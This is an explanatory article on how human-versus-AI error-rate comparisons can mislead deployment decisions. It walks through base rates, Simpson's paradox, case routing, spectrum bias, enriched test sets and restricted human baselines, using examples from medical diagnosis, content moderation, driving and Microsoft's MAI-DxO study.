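# How cherry-picked comparisons of human and AI errors mislead deployment decisions

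## What a comparison of human and AI error rates measures

A comparison of human and AI error rates measures how often an AI system and people make mistakes on the same task. Researchers publish such comparisons to show how far a technology has advanced. Companies, hospitals and regulators use them to decide whether the system should take over work that people now do. These comparisons became routine early in medicine. The cardiologist Eric Topol told Fortune (2020) that about 90% of the papers then appearing pitted machines against doctors, and that this was unnecessary.

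The argument built on these comparisons is that AI should be used because it makes fewer errors than people do. In March 2026, for example, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wrote in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its AI systems for finding adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did, while cutting the rate of mistakes by over 60%. On the same day, Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) that Meta would soon cut back on the outside firms that supply human moderators.

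The claim describes a past test, in which certain reviewers and a certain system judged certain posts and somebody marked the answers by some rule. The deployment decision will affect how future posts are handled, the moderators who would otherwise have handled them, and the people on either side of a mistake. Basing that decision on the claim requires assumptions that are easy to miss: that future posts will resemble the test posts, that the people in the test performed as moderators do at work, and that the marking counted what matters. These assumptions may all hold for Meta's figures, but the company gives no starting rate for its 60% reduction, which could mean a fall from 10 mistakes in 100 to 4, or from 10 in 10,000 to 4.

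### Counting errors

To count errors, a study needs a reference standard that settles which answers are right, such as a biopsy result, a later diagnosis or an expert's label. This standard can be wrong even when it is the best one available. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and adds that it must not take account of the result of the test under study.

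For a yes-or-no task, comparing the system's answers with the reference standard gives four possible outcomes. A true positive is a flagged case that has the condition, and a false positive is a flagged case that doesn't. A false negative is an unflagged case that has the condition, and a true negative is an unflagged case that doesn't. The following example shows an invented system's results on 1,000 cases.

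| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the case | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| System leaves it alone | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the condition, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, called recall in computing, is the share of affected cases that the system flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of unaffected cases that it does not flag, 810 of 900, or 90%. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 170, or about 47%. Precision would be lower if the condition were rarer, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

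The plain error rate counts missed cases and false alarms together, which gives the system 110 errors in 1,000 cases, or 11%. Suppose a human colleague looks at the same 1,000 cases and flags none. The colleague misses all 100 true cases but makes no other mistakes, for an error rate of 10%. That is lower than the system's rate, even though the system catches four in five true cases. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the general point that the further prevalence is from one half, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by giving every case the same answer.

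Most systems produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold, called the operating point, at which the score becomes a yes-or-no decision. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false alarms.

Van Calster and colleagues work through the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the model with a 10% threshold flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, and missed 20 malignancies among the other 316. Its sensitivity was therefore 95% and its specificity 64%. Of its 184 errors, 164 were false alarms that the threshold was meant to allow, so the overall error rate, about one woman in five, makes the model look worse than it is. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine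 needlessly extensive operations for each malignancy that gets the surgery it requires. Clinicians from different countries named reasonable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

Another result from that study shows how a single error rate can mislead. The researchers adjusted the model so that its probabilities matched the observed outcomes more closely. Sensitivity rose, but specificity fell, and the model made more errors overall at the 10% threshold.

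People have operating points too. One radiologist recalls patients on a faint suspicion, while another waits for something definite. When a study finds that an AI system catches more cancers than radiologists do, the system may be better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, or it may flag cases more readily. CMS, the agency that runs the American public insurance programme Medicare, sensibly holds that a test with higher sensitivity is not unambiguously more accurate unless its specificity is at least as high. Meta's March claim roughly fits this rule's form because it includes both more violations caught and fewer mistakes, unlike claims that give only the number of violations caught.

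### What a deployment decision needs

Whoever decides on deployment is choosing between two workflows. A workflow is the whole arrangement in which the work gets done: the people, the software, the review steps, and the route by which a doubtful case reaches somebody senior. The useful comparison is between the harm to expect from the workflow with the AI in it and the harm to expect from the workflow it would replace, on the cases that will actually arrive. For either one, the sum is:

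*expected loss = sum over case types of (share of that type) × sum over error types of (probability of that error in that type × its cost)*

A workflow's average harm per case is share times probability times severity, added up over every type of case and every kind of mistake. The share is the fraction of incoming work that belongs to a given type, such as scans of dense breast tissue or posts in a language with few speakers. The probability is how often the workflow makes a particular mistake on cases of that type, with misses and false alarms counted separately. The severity is how bad that mistake is, including both financial loss and harm to anyone affected, in whatever unit the decision-maker can defend.

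This formula reduces to an ordinary error rate when the test cases appear in their real proportions and every mistake is equally harmful. If each mistake in the table counts as one unit of harm, the system's expected loss is 0.11, the 11% found above. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system's 20 misses and 90 false alarms add up to 270 units of harm and the idle colleague's 100 misses to 900, so the system ranks ahead of the colleague, as one would expect.

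Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use a version with a single case type. They give a false negative a weight of one, so the loss is the probability of a false negative plus the probability of a false positive times its relative weight. They apply this to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding on bail saw an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. A false positive here is cash bail for somebody who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The recommendations did not change the judge's error rate. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, largely because it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often. The judge departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown, so an algorithm's error rate is a poor guide to the error rate of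 a court that uses it.

The formula also helps find the fault in a misleading comparison. Expected harm depends only on the shares, probabilities and costs, so a comparison that misleads about harm must get at least one of them wrong. A test set full of clear-cut cases gets the shares wrong, and leaving out a type of case in effect sets its share to zero. A mistaken reference standard gets the probabilities wrong. So does a test that gives the human comparator, or baseline, meaning the people against whom the study measures the system, less time or information than they have at work. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and found the usual methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure the difference between human and AI performance reliably. A bare count of errors gets the costs wrong whenever one kind of mistake is worse than another.

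An employer might reasonably accept slightly more errors for a much cheaper or faster service, but that argument needs its own defence, separate from the claim that the AI errs less. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year but disputes that cost is the reason for the rollout. It cites tests in which its language models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations.

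### Deliberate and unintended selection

A comparison of human and AI error rates can be just as lopsided when everyone involved is honest as when someone skews it on purpose. The term "cherry-picking" usually refers to deliberate choices, which do happen. For example, a vendor might try its product at six hospitals and advertise the one where it did best, or drop the blurry scans after seeing the results.

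The bail trial is an example of what statisticians call the selective labels problem. If a judge releases somebody without cash bail, the court later learns whether that person turned up and stayed out of trouble. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody can learn how the person would have behaved without it. The records with a usable outcome are therefore mostly those of people a judge thought safe. An analyst who scores an algorithm on those records alone has tested it on a selected group, even though neither the judge nor the analyst set out to bias the test. Hospitals have the same problem when patients get a biopsy only after a doctor becomes suspicious. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026) point out in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* that medical records also reflect the doctor's judgement, and that the choice of tests and the frequency of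 visits can themselves become predictors. A model may then score well by detecting that somebody already suspected the disease.

Leaving out the blurry scans changes the shares and the error probabilities by the same amount whether a marketing department removed them or the archive never held them, so the motive does not matter for the deployment decision. A larger study would not help either, because adding subjects does not reduce a bias, as the FDA guidance notes.

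Motive matters for the remedy. Disclosure rules can restrain a vendor who hides bad results, but outcomes that nobody observed require a different study design. In the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, so the two groups should contain the same proportion of people who would have behaved well if released without bail. Any such person whom the judge did not release that way is a false positive. If the share of people who were released without bail and behaved well is smaller in one group, the share given bail needlessly must be larger by the same amount. This gives the difference in false positives between the groups, but not the number in either.

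### Three fields

Diagnostic AI reads scans, heart traces, laboratory results or patient records and reports signs of disease. Aziz and colleagues distinguish several tasks that often share this name: screening people who have no diagnosis, telling confirmed patients from healthy people, and estimating the risk of a future disease. An error is a missed disease or a false alarm, and a false alarm can lead to an anxious wait, a biopsy or an operation. The reference standard is often better than in other fields, because tissue samples and the passage of time settle many cases. In the United States, a company generally needs the FDA's permission to market a diagnostic device, and a hospital or screening programme then decides whether to use it. Neither step has to show that patients end up healthier, which Aziz and colleagues treat as separate from accuracy.

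In content moderation, AI systems judge whether posts, adverts and accounts break a platform's rules, and they remove, hide or pass them. They can err by leaving up a violation or by taking down or hiding a harmless post. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online) lists the second error among the faults behind complaints inside the company. No independent test can settle whether a borderline joke breaks the rules, so the reference standard is the platform's own reading of them. The platform also runs the comparison and decides whether to deploy the system. Meta says that it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only once it consistently beats current methods. By June 2026 AI did half of the company's content review, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The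 Decoder instead gives the 90% as the share of review requests, for some types of content, that Meta wants to hand to language models by the end of the year. Outside scrutiny is mostly advisory. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it was doing research to develop guidance for the industry.

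Code security tools search software for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Some match the code against known patterns of bad practice, and newer ones use language models to analyze it much as a human reviewer would. After a false positive, a programmer has to spend time confirming that nothing is wrong, and programmers who see too many learn to ignore the tool. A false negative leaves a flaw in a product that people may already be using. The engineering or security team of a single company, or the volunteers who maintain an open-source project, usually decide whether to adopt a tool, and they seldom need a regulator's approval first. Code security also has the weakest reference standard of the three fields, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large working program. A team can estimate a tool's precision by checking the flaws it reports, but measuring sensitivity requires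 a count of all the flaws, including those the tool missed.

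## Comparisons on different mixes of easy and hard cases

An overall error rate depends on the cases as well as on whoever handles them. A radiologist who reads only difficult scans will make more mistakes than an equally good colleague with a routine list. Comparing two overall error rates is fair only if both sides had the same case mix (the proportions of easy, hard, common and rare cases), or if someone has corrected for the difference.

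### Simpson's paradox and direct standardisation

Suppose that people handle 1,000 cases, most of them hard, and an AI system handles another 1,000, most of them easy.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 errors in 200 (2%) | 120 errors in 800 (15%) | 124 errors in 1,000 (12.4%) |
| AI system | 27 errors in 900 (3%) | 20 errors in 100 (20%) | 47 errors in 1,000 (4.7%) |

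The AI had a higher error rate than the people on both the easy cases and the hard ones, but it would still be true to write in a press release that the AI made 62% fewer errors. If each side's error rates on easy and hard cases had stayed the same, the people would have made 33 mistakes on the AI's 1,000 cases, and the AI would have made 166 on the people's cases.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. An overall error rate is an average of the rates for each type of case, weighted by each type's share of the cases. Four-fifths of the people's cases were hard, so their average is close to 15%, while the AI's is close to 3%.

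The repair is direct standardisation. The analyst keeps each side's own error rate for each type of case and applies both sets of rates to one shared case mix, preferably that of the work to come. If 60% of future cases will be easy and 40% hard, the sums are:

*people: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 15% = 7.2%*

*AI system: 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.8%*

The AI now comes out 2.6 percentage points worse. Here the choice of target mix changes only the size of the gap, because the AI is one point worse on easy cases and five points worse on hard ones, which puts the gap between one and five points on any mix. The choice matters much more when the AI is better on one kind of case and humans are better on the other. If the AI's error rate on easy cases were 1% instead of 3%, it would come out ahead only where easy cases made up more than five-sixths of the work. Two hospitals with different mixes could then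 reasonably reach opposite decisions from the same figures.

Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026) used this method on AI systems in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*. They gave two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3, photographs and clinical notes from 200 patients with blistering diseases of the mouth. The set had 50 patients with each of four diseases, a mix no clinic would see. Claude named the right disease in 92% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Both models recognised every case of bullous pemphigoid but did worse on linear IgA bullous dermatosis, where Claude got 76% right and Gemini 60%. The researchers then reweighted the results to a more realistic mix, with 45% bullous pemphigoid and only 5% linear IgA bullous dermatosis. Accuracy rose to 96.8% for Claude and 94.0% for Gemini. Claude's lead, which was statistically clear on the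 balanced set, shrank from 6.0 points to 2.8 and was no longer clear, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 6.0.

The second mix was illustrative, because the researchers had no registry to take it from. They had also told the models to choose among the four diseases, so reweighting the results could not account for patients with any other condition.

### What standardisation cannot fix

Standardisation needs a rule for sorting cases into types, which the analyst must apply in the same way to both sides, regardless of who handled a case or whether they got it right. It also needs enough cases of each type on both sides. If the AI had handled no hard cases, the analyst would have no error rate to reweight for them. In the example, the AI handled only 100 hard cases, so its 20% error rate on them has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29%. The standardised gap of 2.6 points has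 a margin of about 3.6 points either way. These figures do not establish that the AI is worse, but they do rule out anything like the 7.7-point advantage that the pooled rates seemed to show.

Unrecorded differences in difficulty are a deeper problem. Suppose the "hard" category contains both awkward cases and very hard ones, but the records don't distinguish them. People handled 200 awkward cases and 600 very hard ones, and got 6% of the awkward cases and 18% of the very hard ones wrong. The AI handled 80 awkward cases and 20 very hard ones, with error rates of 15% and 40%. The overall error rates on hard cases are then 15% for people and 20% for the AI, exactly as in the table. But if future hard cases divide evenly between awkward and very hard, people will get 12% of them wrong and the AI 27.5%. That gap is 15.5 points, about three times the 5 points the analyst sees. Other hidden splits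 would close the gap or reverse it, and an analyst who has only the labels "easy" and "hard" cannot tell which applies.

Cases that are hard for an AI are not always hard for people. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models of the 2024 generation on 2,133 written medical cases, where each could give a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Individual physicians named the correct diagnosis in about half of all cases. When a model left it off its list, a physician still named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The cases the models missed were therefore harder than average for physicians too, but physicians could still diagnose many of them. An analyst who defines "hard" cases as those where the AI was unsure is therefore selecting cases by the AI's weaknesses.

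The more reliable solution is to design the comparison so that people and the AI face equally difficult cases. They can judge the same cases, which makes the difficulty equal even if no one has measured it, or they can be assigned cases at random, which makes it equal on average.

### How routing raises the human error rate

People often have the harder cases because of the AI system itself. Software commonly closes the easy cases and escalates the rest to a person, as in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. The human error rate then rises because people no longer handle the easy cases.

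A hypothetical content moderation queue receives 1,000 reported posts a day, 600 easy and 400 hard, with the same error rates as in the example. At first, moderators judge every post and make 72 mistakes, a rate of 7.2%. The platform then lets an AI system close 500 of the easy posts, on which it makes 15 mistakes. The moderators keep the other 100 easy posts and all 400 hard ones, and make 62 mistakes.

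| | Posts handled | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators before the AI | 1,000 | 72 | 7.2% |
| Moderators after the AI | 500 | 62 | 12.4% |
| AI system | 500 | 15 | 3.0% |
| Moderators and AI together | 1,000 | 77 | 7.7% |

A manager looking at these figures sees people making four times as many errors per post as the AI. The moderators are no worse at judging any kind of post than before, and there are now five more mistakes a day across the whole queue. If the manager responds by giving the AI every post, the total will rise to 98 mistakes a day.

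Real platforms sort posts in much this way. Software easily recognises copies of images that the platform has already banned, so those posts leave the human queue early. Moderators tend to be left with satire, new slang, borderline threats and disputes over earlier removals. As AI takes over more of Meta's content review, the measured error rate of the remaining moderators is likely to rise even if their judgement stays just as good. Meta's claims that its systems make fewer mistakes than people avoid this problem only to the extent that both judged the same posts. A platform can ensure this with little effort by drawing a random sample of incoming posts before the software sorts them, then giving every post in the sample to both the software and the moderators.

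The same thing happens in imaging triage, where software reads scans first and clears those that look plainly normal. Suppose 950 of 1,000 scans come from healthy people, and of those 950, 700 are plainly clear and 250 show old scars or ambiguous shadows. A radiologist who wrongly recalls 1% of the clear scans and 12% of the ambiguous ones makes 37 false alarms, for a specificity of 96%. If the software clears the 700 first, the radiologist makes only 30 false alarms, but specificity falls to 88% because the 250 ambiguous scans are the only healthy ones left to read. If the software clears a scan with a faint cancer on it, no radiologist will see it, and the miss will not count against the software unless somebody follows up with the patient.

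Doctors can also produce this effect by choosing which patients to test. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a diabetes test designed to screen the general population. General practitioners will probably use it first on patients who have symptoms or risk factors. In that group the test will have a higher sensitivity and a lower specificity than its developers measured, because the practitioners have already filtered out many people who are clearly well.

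Drivers also choose which miles to give to automation. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, has mostly been used on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. For the second quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.69 million miles with Autopilot on, against one per 0.702 million for the average American vehicle on all roads (Electrek, 2025). InsideEVs complained that Tesla does not publish how many of the Autopilot miles were on highways, so outsiders cannot adjust the comparison for road type. Such an adjustment can make a large difference. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined a manufacturer's claim that its more automated cars crashed 43% less often than its less automated ones, and found a difference of only 10% after allowing for freeway driving. Tesla's newer reports on Full Self-Driving,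 which a driver must still supervise, do separate highways from other roads. But the national data have no matching split, so Tesla estimates one from its own manually driven cars, and Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that the company's definition of a highway is unclear. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a better comparison. Its researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) calculated human crash rates for individual urban areas, separating freeways from surface streets. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the cities where it operates, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse, on about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. This is far stronger evidence than a comparison with a national average, although it applies to the kind of road the taxis use, which Quartz (2026)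 describes as urban and mapped in advance.

### Clear disease against clear health

Researchers who assemble a test set also choose its case mix, and the most convenient mix is misleading. In this approach, called a case-control design, they take patients with a firm diagnosis from a hospital's files, add healthy people from elsewhere, and count how often the test tells the two groups apart. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978 that a study with too narrow a range of people, sick or well, can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. The resulting change in measured accuracy is called spectrum bias. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because a test's accuracy really does differ from one group of people to another.

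A blood test for bowel cancer shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the mix of cases. In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett describe the history of carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that some tumours release. Early researchers found raised levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum. Healthy people had much lower levels, and doctors hoped to use the test for diagnosis or even screening. Later researchers tried the test on people with less advanced cancer, and on people with other cancers or bowel disorders that a doctor might confuse with bowel cancer. It was far less accurate in these groups, and doctors gave up using it for diagnosis and screening.

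Patient.info's *Carcinoembryonic antigen* gives the test's sensitivity by cancer stage. At one common threshold, the level is raised in 3% of patients at the earliest stage, and in 25%, 45% and 65% at the three later ones. Two researchers can therefore measure the same test correctly and report very different sensitivities. One who recruits only last-stage patients will report 65%, while one whose patients are 40% earliest-stage, 30% second, 20% third and 10% last will report about 24%.

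Most diseases come in degrees, but a diagnosis is a yes or a no. A slightly inaccurate blood sugar reading won't change the diagnosis of a patient whose true level is far above the cut-off for diabetes, but it can put a patient near the cut-off on the wrong side. A test's error rate therefore depends on how many people are near the cut-off. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In one, people's true values followed a single bell curve, with many close to the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the other, the sick and the well formed two separate humps with few people between them, as they might if patients came from a hospital and controls from the community, and the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%.

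This makes spectrum bias harder to correct than a simple difference in prevalence. An analyst can recalculate precision for a rarer disease if sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but spectrum bias changes them too. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. In a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, sensitivity and specificity were both 97%, which would give a patient who tests positive a 78% chance of having a bacterial infection. In a study of the general population, they were 72% and 92%, which lowers that chance to 50%. A doctor who relied on the first study would be much too confident in prescribing antibiotics after a positive test, even after adjusting correctly for prevalence.

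Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies of diagnostic tests in 1999 and found that case-control designs overstated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold, a result that *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has odds of 4 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 9 in the second, so its ratio is 36. A threefold overstatement would raise the ratio to 108, which is what the same test would score if its specificity were 96%. Readers would then expect about 4 false alarms per 100 healthy people, when the test actually produces 10.

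Other researchers repeated the exercise in 2006 on 487 studies and found that designs comparing severe cases with healthy controls inflated the ratio 4.9-fold. However, only five of the studies had such a design, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the figure adds little to the earlier one. There was firmer evidence that studies overstated the ratio by about 50% when they did not enrol patients consecutively, which leaves room to skip the complicated ones. Selection could also lower the ratio. It was about half as high in studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test as in studies that chose patients by their symptoms.

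The size of the bias thus varies a good deal from test to test. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a recent review of a rapid laboratory test, found that excluding four studies with separate control groups did not materially change the overall result. The five remaining studies had a combined sensitivity of 80%, but the confidence interval ran from 59% to 92%, so the review could have missed a moderate bias.

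Diagnostic AI is prone to the same problem, because developers often need large collections of labelled images and clear-cut images are the easiest to label. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a case-control design may inflate an algorithm's measured performance, since it leaves out patients with several illnesses at once and conditions that imitate the disease. If radiologists read the same clear-cut images, their scores will rise too, and the comparison may not show who is better at the doubtful ones. If the AI is scored on clear-cut images and the radiologists on ordinary practice, the comparison unfairly favours the AI. Usher-Smith and colleagues rule out this kind of comparison between a new test's results in a hospital case-control study and the record of a national screening programme.

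### Why reader studies add extra disease

In a reader study, radiologists or other specialists interpret a fixed set of scans under test conditions, often so that researchers can compare them with an AI system. Researchers usually enrich the set by including far more diseased cases than appear in normal work, because a set with the normal share of disease would have to be very large. If one screening scan in 200 shows cancer, a study that needs 100 cancers must include 20,000 scans, and ten radiologists would have to make 200,000 readings. With a set of 100 cancers and 100 healthy scans, they would make 2,000. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, report that when they evaluated hearing screening at school entry, low prevalence compelled them to recruit affected and unaffected children separately, although they knew the risk of spectrum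 bias.

Enrichment can reverse a ranking even if it doesn't change either side's sensitivity or specificity. Suppose an AI system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, while radiologists have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93%.

| | Enriched set: 100 cancers in 200 scans | Screening: 100 cancers in 20,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10 missed, 15 false alarms (12.5% errors) | 10 missed, 2,985 false alarms (15.0% errors) |
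| Radiologists | 20 missed, 7 false alarms (13.5% errors) | 20 missed, 1,393 false alarms (7.1% errors) |

On the enriched set, the AI finds ten more cancers and raises eight more false alarms, which looks clearly worthwhile. In screening, finding the same ten extra cancers comes with 1,592 more false alarms. Using the AI may still be justified, but a hospital that saw only the enriched set would not know it had to weigh that many false alarms. Test sets for code security tools create the same problem when half the code samples are flawed.

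The true prevalence is usually known, so researchers can reweight sensitivity and specificity to it, as in the right-hand column, but they have to get it from outside the study. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* points out that when researchers sample people with and without the disease separately, their data contain no information about how likely a person is to have it, before or after the test. Reweighting also assumes that the cancers in the set are as hard to see as those in the clinic. Researchers can enrich a set with hard cases as well as with cases of disease. Microsoft's October 2026 study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, for example, used one set of very hard published cases and another of more typical emergency cases. Good results on one kind of set are weak evidence of how well a system would do on the other.

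People may also behave differently on an enriched set. A radiologist who normally sees one cancer in 200 scans, but now sees one in every two, has reason to treat a faint shadow as suspicious. Sensitivity is then likely to rise and specificity to fall, so neither figure reflects the radiologist's usual work. An AI system with a fixed threshold does not adapt in this way, but its developers might have chosen the threshold on an enriched set, where there are few false alarms because there are few healthy scans. Hospitals that use the system at that threshold can expect many more false alarms.

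## Which humans were tested, and under what conditions

The people tested in a comparison set the standard for the AI system. Researchers lower that standard when they test generalists on work that specialists normally do, rush people, or take away their reference books. Moving people from the clinic to a laboratory, where no patient is harmed by their mistakes, is sometimes enough to lower it.

Radiologists call this last problem the laboratory effect. For a paper of that name, Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms under study conditions, including some they had already read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists had done better in the clinic and had differed less from one another there. One likely reason is that missing a cancer can be fatal for a patient in the clinic but harms nobody in a study. The study's enriched mix of cases may be another.

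An AI system gives the same output for a scan in the clinic and in a study, so when its accuracy is close to the radiologists', the laboratory effect can change which of them scores higher. Suppose radiologists catch 88% of cancers in the clinic and 83% in a study, while the software catches 86% in both, and false alarms are equal. The software will score three points higher in the study, but a hospital that replaces its radiologists because of that result will catch 86% of cancers instead of 88%. The finding by Gur and colleagues comes from one small group of mammogram readers, so it cannot serve as a standard correction for other studies. But a research team can use the same method to measure the effect in its own readers, by including scans those readers have already read at work.

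### Microsoft's 2025 test

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play a panel of five physicians, who debate what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. In June 2025, Microsoft reported that the best version of MAI-DxO solved 85.5% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 practising physicians averaged 20% (King and Nori, 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*).

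For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned 304 consecutive cases that the journal had published between 2017 and 2025 into simulated consultations. The participant, human or AI, first read a summary of two or three sentences and could then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, held the full case file and revealed only what the participant explicitly asked for. If someone ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because early trials had shown that participants could tell from the answer "not available" that they were on the wrong track. Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found eight potentially problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

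Another language model then graded the diagnosis from one to five. A four or five counted as correct, meaning that the core disease was right and treatment would hardly change. When physicians regraded 112 of the answers, they disagreed with the model's grade on five answers and thought it was too strict on four of them.

The physicians used the same gatekeeper through a text chat, so both sides began with the same facts and could get the same answers. This makes the comparison better than many. But a text chat suits language models more than doctors, because the doctors could not use their skill in examining a patient by sight and touch.

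Seventeen of the 21 physicians worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Their median experience was 12 years. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, and King and Nori add that the physicians had no colleagues or textbooks to consult. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and did not learn whether their answers were right.

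Nori and colleagues had a good reason to ban search engines, because physicians could have found the original cases and their answers online. They also wanted to keep out the AI summaries that search engines now show. Neither reason justifies banning textbooks or calls to colleagues. King and Nori defend the wider ban as allowing a fair comparison with "raw human performance". Researchers may well want to measure that, but it is of little use to a hospital, whose patients see doctors who can look things up. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* listed the restrictions and asked whether the system was finding rare diseases ("zebras") rather than recognising common ones ("horses").

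The simulation also didn't let participants refer a patient to a specialist, as good generalists often do with baffling cases. Participants could only ask questions, order tests or make a diagnosis. A family doctor who suspected an unusual cancer and would have sent the patient to an oncologist the same day had to name the cancer or be marked wrong. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that generalists might refer such cases in practice and describe their figure for physicians as a first-order approximation.

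Some other differences between the two sides matter little. The AI's 85.5% covers all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only the 56 most recent. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so this difference did not create the AI's lead. Microsoft's developers had refined MAI-DxO on the other 248 cases, which gave them practice with the format, but o3, the OpenAI model underneath, scored 78.6% with only a short, basic prompt. Memory of the published cases probably doesn't explain the lead either, because most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended.

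Sample size is not a serious worry either. The physicians gave 764 diagnoses, but on only 56 cases, and answers to the same case are not independent. Even if all the answers on a case carried no more information than one, the margin of error around the physicians' 20% would be about 10 points either way, much smaller than the gap of more than 65 points.

King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO was more accurate than the physicians and ordered cheaper tests. That was true of a version with a spending limit, which scored 79.9% and ordered about $2,400 of care per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. The version that scored 85.5% ran several simulated panels at once and spent $7,184 per case, 2.4 times as much as the physicians. Readers could wrongly combine the higher score with the claim of lower cost, but Microsoft did not test a version that achieved both.

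### What changed when physicians had references

Microsoft dealt with the most obvious criticism in the version that *Science* published in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO now scored 83% on the 304 journal cases. Physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. Microsoft also added more typical emergency department cases, on which the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

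| Test | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct | Gap in points | AI errors per 100 physician errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 65.6 | 18 |
| 2026, journal cases, no references | 83% | 22% | 61 | 22 |
| 2026, journal cases, with references | 83% | 36% | 47 | 27 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 | 38 |

The AI leads in every row, but its lead is half as large in the last row as in the first, and the rows in between help show why.

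The effect of references is the easiest to isolate, because the second and third rows have the same cases and the same AI score. Physicians with references scored 14 points higher than those without, an increase of nearly two-thirds, which closed a little under a quarter of the gap with the AI. Attributing this difference to references assumes that the two groups of physicians were otherwise similar. If any physicians found the published case while searching, that would have raised their score, so it cannot explain why the AI stayed ahead.

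Everything else that changed on the journal cases between 2025 and 2026 accounts for only 4.6 points, with the AI's score falling by 2.5 and the unaided physicians' score rising by 2.1. These small changes could reflect a different version of the system, a different group of physicians, or chance.

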